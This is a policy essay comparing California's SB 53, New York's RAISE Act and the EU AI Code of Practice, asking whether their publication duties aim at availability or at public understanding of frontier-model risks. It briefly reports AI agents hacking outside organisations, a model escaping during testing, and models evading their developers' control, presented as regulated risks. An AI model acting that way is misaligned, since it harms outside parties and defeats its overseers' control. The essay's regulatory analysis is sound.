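# Whether frontier AI transparency laws aim at availability or at public understanding

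## The three laws and the difference between publishing and informing

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage those models' gravest risks and what their own risk assessments found. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") sets out how developers can meet duties under the AI Act.

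The word "transparency" can refer to different goals. A company that puts a 200-page technical document on its website has made the contents public, but the people who live with the risk may know no more than before. Lawmakers could want such a document as a record anyone can consult, as evidence for governments and specialists, or as a way to help the public understand the risk it bears. A law that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly, so it matters which of them California, New York and the EU had in mind.

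### Frontier models and who knows their dangers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, a process called training. The trained model can write, program, answer questions about chemistry, or work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computing that went into training, which can be counted. Both state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The amount of computing is only a rough indicator of what a model can do.

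Developers don't program a frontier model's abilities directly, so they have to discover them by testing, and they hold most of the means to test. Their staff can examine early versions and versions without safeguards, read records of what users ask for, and use the model in-house before release. Outsiders can do little more than question the released product. The Code is meant to narrow this gap. Signatories are to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safety constraints, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

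An episode from 2026 illustrates the imbalance. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Anthropic, a leading developer, had disclosed finding and blocking attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Outsiders could hardly have seen those attempts, and the public learned of them because the company disclosed them.

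### California: SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown switch, adopt safety protocols before training and undergo annual outside audits, with penalties tied to the cost of a model's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom then convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Wiener based SB 53 on its June 2025 report.

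The new bill largely replaced operating rules with disclosure requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the bill as Wiener's attempt to reach similar goals through transparency and reporting. Lawmakers narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosures; summaries of those assessments now go to a state office in confidence. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

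The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit the most serious risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments in a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report of basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

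So the law Newsom signed keeps the kind of threshold he had objected to. The legislature conceded part of his point, finding that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise each year on whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

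What the developers must report on is "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
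- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in share prices as damage, and it excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A Californian who worries about losing a job to AI, or about what a chatbot tells a child, gets nothing from these publication duties, however well a company performs them.

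The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, a short list of events that includes death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its version was much tougher than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two bills, it prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

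Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes were made through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that amends the first, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The final act uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and borrows its language on frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

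New York kept some features of its own. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. More important for publication, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may write regulations that include "additional reporting or publication requirements", so New York could expand what companies must tell the public without another vote of its legislature. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

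The office, known as DIGIT, is still being set up. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Spangler reported that developer registration would begin in November and enforcement in January. No company has yet had to publish anything under the RAISE Act, so the only evidence about New York's aims is the act's text and its sponsors' statements about it.

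### The European Union: the Code of Practice

Europe arrived at publication differently. The AI Act obliges the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out that the Act leaves open how to do this, so neither companies nor regulators could tell whether companies were complying. The Code is meant to settle this. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

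The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Despite its name, the transparency chapter mainly has developers keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and for businesses that build on them. It encourages public release but doesn't require it. The safety and security chapter, which covers the management of large-scale harm, has developers give the AI Office a full Model Report on each model and publish summaries only where this is needed to reduce risk.

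The EU's rules have wider coverage than the American state laws. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties on systemic risk begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and apply regardless of the developer's revenue. *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's Voluntary AI Safety Guidelines*, a news report, noted that Meta's Llama 4 is above the 10^25 threshold. The EU rules also cover a broader set of risks, which includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

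Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act.

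The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postpones other parts of the Act, does not directly affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still being negotiated. The Lawfare article also raised doubts about the office's resources, citing a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended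 at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The office has started all the same. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That case raises a legal problem because the Act may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted.

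### Federal moves against the state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order does not repeal a state statute, and Congress poses the greater threat to both laws.

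In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

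SB 53 remains in force because a draft federal bill does not displace state law. If the House version did pass, federal law would still require developers to publish, and Congress would have to decide whom that requirement was meant to serve.

### Available, usable, understood

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help someone fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The model does better than most of the virologists who took the same test. The developer reports the score in its system card, the long technical document that developers publish with a new model.

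Once the card is online, the result is *available*, since anyone who looks for it can obtain it. Whether it is *usable* depends on the reader. A biologist can judge how much the score proves if the card explains what the questions covered, how the company chose the human experts and whether the safeguards were switched on. A voter needs something else, perhaps a few sentences on what kind of person the model could help, what the company has done about it and what danger remains. The result is *understood* only when readers have grasped it. One would have to ask voters to find out, because the card can't show what they understood, and they may have learned about the result from a newspaper without ever opening the card.

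The British philosopher Onora O'Neill drew much the same distinction in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She argued that openness is a remedy for secrecy but not necessarily for deception, and that a flood of unsorted information can leave people more confused than before. Her 2006 essay "Transparency and the Ethics of Communication" adds that disclosure is complete once the material is out, even if nobody reads it, whereas communication needs an audience that can follow the material and judge whether to believe it. Her argument concerns what it takes to inform someone. Unread disclosures may still be useful, since a company may behave better merely because someone could look.

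The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, turned similar ideas into a standard for research data. Its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*, from a working group that included O'Neill, called for "intelligent openness". Data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable, and what makes data intelligible depends on the audience. The Society used "usable" mainly to mean that other researchers could reuse the data. For risk disclosures, "usable" has to mean more broadly that a given reader can find the information, understand it, check it and act on it.

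A developer can guarantee that a document is available and, with effort, can make it usable for a particular kind of reader. But it cannot guarantee that anyone understands the document, and fining it because the public paid no attention would be unreasonable. A law that aims at public understanding will therefore require steps that make understanding more likely.

### Three tests of a law's aim

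The most obvious evidence of a law's aim is its stated purpose. Findings enacted by a legislature carry more weight than a press release, and the two can suggest different aims. In SB 53, the legislature declares an intent "to create more transparency" but doesn't say for whom. The Office of Governor Newsom's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as "helping build public trust". Public trust is different from public understanding, since people trust companies they know almost nothing about.

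A purpose is easy to state, so the duties a law imposes are a stricter test of its aim. The test depends on what a developer must produce, in what form and for which reader. A law that requires developers to post a document makes that document available. If developers must also describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to check them, specialists can use the document. Requiring plain wording that has been tested on ordinary readers would be a step towards public understanding.

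It also matters what counts as a breach, because a duty that no authority can enforce may have little effect. The test is whether any regulator could act against a company that publishes everything on time and in good faith, but in prose that only its own engineers can follow.

The EU's 2001 medicines directive passes all three tests. It states that patients should be able to use their medicines correctly on the basis of full and comprehensible information. It requires the leaflet in a packet of medicine to be clear and understandable and to reflect consultation with the patients who will read it. Authorities must refuse to authorise a medicine whose leaflet does not meet these requirements.

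For AI laws, the tests may well give different answers. A legislature can hope for an informed public but require companies only to publish, relying on journalists and researchers to explain what the companies post. Its purpose is then broader than the duty it imposes, so anyone who read only the duty would misunderstand the aim.

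## What each law requires developers to publish

New York copied most of its publication duties from California. California's are all in section 22757.12 of the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and they concern the safety framework and the transparency report.

### California's safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

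1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which it would judge a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
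5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

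The law lists topics the company must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company chooses its own thresholds. It can describe its approach to outside assessment in one sentence and, on a literal reading of the law, could simply state that it seldom uses outside assessors. It also sets the criterion for when a model counts as "substantially modified", which determines when it must publish a new report.

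The legislature deliberately left out standards. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that used transparency to achieve safety and accountability. That choice fits poorly with the act's own findings, in which the legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The act standardises only the headings, so two companies can cover all ten matters and still leave readers unable to compare them. For example, one may state its threshold for biological weapons as a test score and the other as a judgement by its own experts.

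The phrase "clearly and conspicuously", which the act doesn't define, is the closest it comes to requiring that developers make themselves understood. Both adverbs modify "publish", which suggests that a developer must put the framework where visitors to its site will notice it, but that how the framework reads is up to the developer. Other parts of the act support this narrow reading, because the legislature made plainer demands when it wanted to. A report of a critical safety incident to the state must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers must give the staff who handle these risks "clear notice" of their rights as whistleblowers, and one permitted way is a yearly written notice that each of them must acknowledge. So the drafters had thought about plain wording and about whether a message reaches its readers, but they put neither requirement on the documents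 meant for the public.

The narrow reading of "clearly" is the more natural one, although a court could hold that a developer hasn't "clearly" published a document that an ordinary visitor can't follow. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and one of its findings is that the public needs timely and accurate information. But information can be timely and accurate even if only specialists can understand it, and the court would have to derive a readability standard from one adverb.

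A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. A company can therefore work under looser rules for up to a month before anyone outside it finds out. It also doesn't have to keep the old version online or mark what has changed. Readers need to know what changed to make use of the justification, and finding out may require comparing the new text with a saved copy of the old one.

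### California's transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company therefore needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however powerful the model is.

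Every report contains seven items: the developer's website, a means for a natural person to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These are the kinds of facts found on a product label, and only the intended uses and restrictions have much to do with danger. The website address adds little because the report appears on that website. The means of contact gives readers someone to ask if they don't understand the report, but the act doesn't require anyone to answer.

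Large developers add four summaries, covering:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps they took with this model to fulfil their framework.

The required summaries are the part of the act that comes closest to telling people what danger a model poses, but developers don't have to include much in them. A developer has to summarise how far outsiders took part, but this doesn't require it to publish what they found. The act also doesn't set a length for a summary or specify who it is for. A summary may be harder to read than the full document, because explanations are usually cut first.

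The developer doesn't have to write a separate document either. If it publishes the required information as part of a larger one, "including a system card or model card", it counts as complying with the relevant paragraph of the act. One of those paragraphs contains the words "clearly and conspicuously", so by the letter of the act, a company whose system card includes the information anywhere has met that requirement too. The clause doesn't cover the safety framework, so a company that buried its framework in a longer document would have a weaker defence.

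The act encourages but explicitly does not require developers to make disclosures that match or surpass industry best practice. A report can therefore comply while falling short of what good companies already do. The penalty clause also shows this. It applies when a large developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", so the attorney general would have to identify something that the act requires and the document lacks. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report also breaks the law, but the clause sets no penalty for it.

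### Redactions

A developer may redact information from either document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The duty to describe redactions helps readers assess what remains. Suppose the developer that tested its model on failed virus experiments cuts the names of the viruses from its report. If it explains that it removed them to avoid guiding an attacker, a biologist knows what sort of information is missing and can judge how strong the score still is as evidence. Without that explanation, the biologist might not realise that anything was missing.

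The weakness is that the company decides which redactions are necessary. No official approves them beforehand, and section 22757.12 doesn't require the company to send the unredacted text to anyone. The attorney general could dispute a redaction afterwards, and the five-year rule at least preserves the evidence.

### New York's "in detail"

Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats nearly all of this word for word, including the ten matters, the annual review, the 30-day rule, the seven items, the four summaries, the system-card clause and the redaction rules. It differs in the opening of the framework clause, which requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten matters, while California requires one that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them.

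Lawyers have paid little attention to this difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the clause as using "the same language" as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's note to clients, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says the framework must explain how the developer does each thing, but doesn't mention detail. The difference may disappear in practice anyway, because a company will probably write one framework for both states. That framework would have to meet New York's wording, so Californians would benefit from it too.

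Describing how a company "approaches" outside testing is different from describing in detail how it "handles" it. A company can describe its approach by stating a general attitude, such as "we engage qualified external experts where appropriate." To describe in detail how it handles outside testing, it would presumably have to explain which models it gives testers, at what stage, with how much access, and what happens when they find a problem.

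Both laws give developers an incentive to be vague. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the state can penalise them for breaking any specific promise they make. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible, in the vaguest terms available. The words "in detail" in New York's law also counter this incentive, because they make vagueness a legal risk too.

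Whether the extra detail makes a framework more usable depends on the reader. It nearly always helps evaluation researchers. They can do very little with a statement that the company "sets rigorous thresholds for biological risk", but if the framework gives the threshold, the test that measures it and the margin of safety, they can argue that the threshold is too high or the test too easy.

A more detailed framework can be less useful to most other readers. A voter may want to know whether the company would hold back a model it found too dangerous. One sentence could answer that, but the voter is less likely to find it in an 80-page document than in an eight-page one. A short, plain summary at the front of a detailed framework would serve both the voter and readers who want the detail, but New York doesn't require one.

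The words "in detail" also apply only to the framework. For the transparency report, New York requires the same "summaries" as California. People in New York will have a right to detail about how a company tests its models and to a summary of what the tests found, though most specialists would want the reverse.

New York leaves out California's encouragement to follow best practice, without replacing it. A larger difference is that DIGIT, the new state office, can write rules. It could specify what counts as "in detail" or as publishing conspicuously. The act gives examples of what else the office could require, such as that developers provide information after a critical safety incident or send it their frameworks. The examples don't include readability, but the list is open-ended.

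DIGIT will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. This is a small addition, but it gives the public an official record of which companies must publish these documents. SB 53 provides for no such list. Registration has opened, and in November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

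### What Europe's AI Office receives

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* is written mainly for the AI Office, which receives each company's full Framework and its Model Reports.

A signatory's Framework covers many of the same topics as an American one, but the company must commit to more. It must define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Neither state law requires such a forecast, though it is probably what many people would most like to know. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it. Each update comes with a version number and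 a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, which readers in California do not get.

The Model Report is more demanding than anything in the American laws. The company must explain in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must include every evaluation result relevant to the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test and, where a human comparison exists, how the model compared with humans. It must also attach any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The report also covers how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

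For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that someone else can interpret the results independently. In the virology case, an official could read five of the model's answers and see whether it had diagnosed the failed experiment or only given an answer that sounded right. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough. Someone who has only the summary required by SB 53 must trust the company's account of what the score means.

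The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, provided it submits an interim report explaining why it is going ahead. For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the company can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

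### What Europe's public receives

Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing a "summarised version" of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would undermine those safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information.

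Under the condition, a company has to publish when doing so would help someone assess or reduce a systemic risk. For example, outside researchers might catch an error in its tests, or hospitals might need warning of a new kind of cyberattack. A citizen's wish to know what risks a company is running doesn't meet the condition by itself.

How often companies must publish a summary depends on how one reads "necessary". On a strict reading, publication is hardly ever necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risks itself, while on a generous reading it nearly always is, because more reviewers find more mistakes. The measure gives some support to the generous reading. It exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and the drafters would have had little reason to write an exemption from a duty that seldom arose. They probably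 intended companies to normally publish a summary for any model outside this exemption. The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company decides first, and the AI Office, which has the full report, can disagree.

The exemption depends on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been through the full risk process, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model will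 rarely qualify, since companies release flagships because they score higher, but a cheaper version of last year's model might. The company can skip the public summary for any model that qualifies, but it can skip the summary of its Framework only if all its models qualify. The American laws have no such exemption, so a frontier model that is weaker than its predecessor still needs a transparency report.

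The rules on omissions also differ. An American developer must describe what it redacted and why, but it never has to show the full text to anyone outside the company. Under the Code, the AI Office sees nearly everything, but Measure 10.2 doesn't require the company to tell the public where it has removed something, so a European reader of a summary may not know how much is missing.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers the public even less. It has companies post only contact information, so that the AI Office and the businesses that build on a model know where to ask for its documentation. Signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose the documentation itself to the public, in whole or in part, so a company can satisfy this provision by considering disclosure and deciding against it. The AI Act separately requires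 providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but that concerns where a model's data came from and has little to do with what the model might do.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argues in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that the last round of drafting concentrated on the companies that provide the models and passed over a wealth of evidence on how to make transparency meaningful. Without that, it warns, transparency may produce "a false sense of security". The criticism is strong against the parts of the Code that concern the public but much weaker against the Model Report, which was plainly designed with care to give the AI Office what it needs to check a claim.

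### The duties side by side

The last column of the table lists what would break the two state laws or, for the Code, what would depart from a signatory's commitments.

| Clause | What must exist | Where | For whom | In what form | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework (large developers) | Description of the developer's approach to ten matters | Its website | No reader specified | "Clearly and conspicuously" published, with any redactions described | No framework, a missing topic, or a material change still unpublished after 30 days |
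| SB 53, basic report (all frontier developers) | Seven facts about the developer and model | Its website, by the time of release | No reader specified, though any person must have a way to make contact | Separate report or part of a system card | A late, missing or incomplete report (penalties for large developers only) |
| SB 53, risk summaries (large developers) | Four summaries on risk assessment and related steps | In the transparency report | No reader specified | Summaries of any length, in any style | Leaving out one of the four |
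| RAISE Act, safety framework (large developers) | Detailed description of how the developer handles the same ten matters | Its website | No reader specified | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, or a framework too vague to count as detailed |
| RAISE Act, transparency report | The same seven facts and, from large developers, the same four summaries | Its website, by the time of release | No reader specified | As in California, unless DIGIT adds requirements | As in California |
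| Code, full Framework | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, safeguards, forecasts | Sent to the AI Office within five business days of approval | The AI Office | Unredacted, with a changelog for updates | Withholding or redacting it |
| Code, full Model Report | Justification for release, test results, samples, outside reports | Provided to the AI Office by market release, or shortly after with permission | The AI Office | Unredacted, except where national security law requires | A late, missing or incomplete report |
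| Code, Measure 10.2 | Summaries of both documents, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The company's website, for example | The public, with no particular reader specified | High-level descriptions, with removals | Publishing nothing when publication was necessary |
| Code, Transparency chapter | Technical documentation of the model | Kept by the company and supplied as needed | The AI Office and businesses building on the model | Optional standard form | Refusing a valid request (keeping it from the public breaches nothing) |

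### A 300-page system card

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a new model and, on the same day, posts a 300-page system card linked from the launch announcement. The seven basic facts are on the first two pages. The risk summary begins on page 212, and a typical sentence in it reads: "Under helpful-only elicitation the model exceeded the median expert baseline on protocol troubleshooting; residual uplift remains sub-threshold for Tier 3."

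People who evaluate AI models professionally can understand this sentence, which is on page 212, but almost anyone else would learn nothing from it. It means that the model, with its safeguards off, did better than the typical expert at working out why an experiment had failed, but the company believes the help the model would give an attacker is still below the level at which its strictest precautions begin.

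In California the card complies, as long as the passage covers all four required summaries. The system-card clause determines where the summary may appear, and no clause governs how it must read. The attorney general would have a case if the company had posted the card a week after release or had listed its tests without the results. The same would be true if page 1 had assured readers that the model posed no serious danger while page 212 indicated otherwise, because the act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the card is complete, punctual and honest but hardly anyone can follow it, the attorney general can rely only on the word "clearly" and the direction to construe the act liberally. The system-card clause counters the argument based on "clearly", and a court can't easily use the direction to override such a specific clause.

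The same card would comply in New York once the RAISE Act applies. The words "in detail" apply to the framework, not to the card. DIGIT could change this by rule. If it ordered companies to move the risk summary to the front of the card, a developer could reply that the statute already lets the information appear anywhere in a larger document. Requiring an additional document, such as a two-page summary for general readers, would be safer, because the act expressly allows for additional publication requirements.

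Under the Code, the company first has to satisfy the AI Office. It may deliver its Model Report through a public link, so a sufficiently complete system card could serve as the report. The specialist language would not be a problem, since the AI Office's readers are specialists. The summary on page 212 would not be enough. The card would also need the justification for release, the full test results, the random samples and the other required material, so it would disclose an unusual amount.

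The card might also have to serve as the public summary under Measure 10.2, and whether it would qualify is less certain than under either state's law. The measure requires "high-level descriptions" of the results, and a string of test jargon is arguably not high-level. The chapter's recitals also call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If publication was necessary because hospital managers had to prepare for a new kind of attack, a summary they can't follow hasn't met that need. The Code offers the public less than the American laws do, yet on this reading it gives a regulator better grounds for objecting to an unreadable document. The company would reply that it published the summary for outside researchers, who can read it, and Measure 10.2 doesn't specify which interpretation is right.

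## The view that the laws create a public record to hold companies to

On one view of the state laws, lawmakers wanted companies to put their safety promises in writing so that the state could enforce them. This can work even if the public never studies the documents, just as a signed contract changes how both parties behave even if nobody reads it for years. If the laws work this way, their aim is availability, and availability is enough. It then hardly matters that California's attorney general could do little about a risk summary that is accurate and published on time but unreadable to almost everyone.

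### How a promise becomes enforceable

Until 2026, a developer's safety framework was a voluntary policy. The leading American companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow their frameworks, but a company that broke its promise faced little more than criticism. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, though only the attorney general can sue.

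The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Late in the drafting, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A statement must meet both conditions, so a false claim made honestly but carelessly can still break the law.

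Suppose the developer whose model outscored virologists had promised in its framework to have outsiders test the safeguards before it released any such model. Skipping the test would violate the framework. If its system card then claimed that it had followed the framework, that would probably be a second violation. To prove either violation, the attorney general would need the published text and evidence of what the company did.

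New York's RAISE Act has the same compliance duty and a similar ban on false statements, with a maximum fine that rises from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations. However, the law firm Davis Polk points out that the act provides no way to enforce its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk itself. On this reading, New York could penalise a company for falsely claiming to have followed its framework but not for falsely claiming that its model was harmless. California can penalise a large developer for either false claim.

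A company's own staff may be the people who most need to read its framework. Engineers know whether a promised test took place, and once the promise is binding, they know that skipping the test is illegal. SB 53 protects employees who handle these risks if they report violations, although lawmakers removed contractors from the protection shortly before the bill passed. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes, so New York relies more on outsiders to notice a breach.

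The drafting history gives this view some support. In July 2025 the bill required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol that covered its topics "in specific detail", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed "in specific detail" and added "comply with". The word "implement" arguably implied compliance already, but the final act made the duty explicit and attached a penalty to it. The changes therefore strengthened what the state could enforce while reducing what readers would learn. Lawmakers may simply have been bargaining, since the trade groups seeking amendments welcomed the change in the level of detail.

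### Who argues this way

When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he argued that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field" and makes the industry more accountable (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Governor Hochul similarly described the final RAISE Act as "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols".

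Anthropic made this argument more fully in its letter supporting SB 53, writing that companies would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It said that it and several rivals already published frameworks, but that competition might tempt them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes unless the law bound all of them. On this argument, the law could succeed without telling the public anything new, because its benefit is in stopping companies from cutting back. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by practices it was already paying for.

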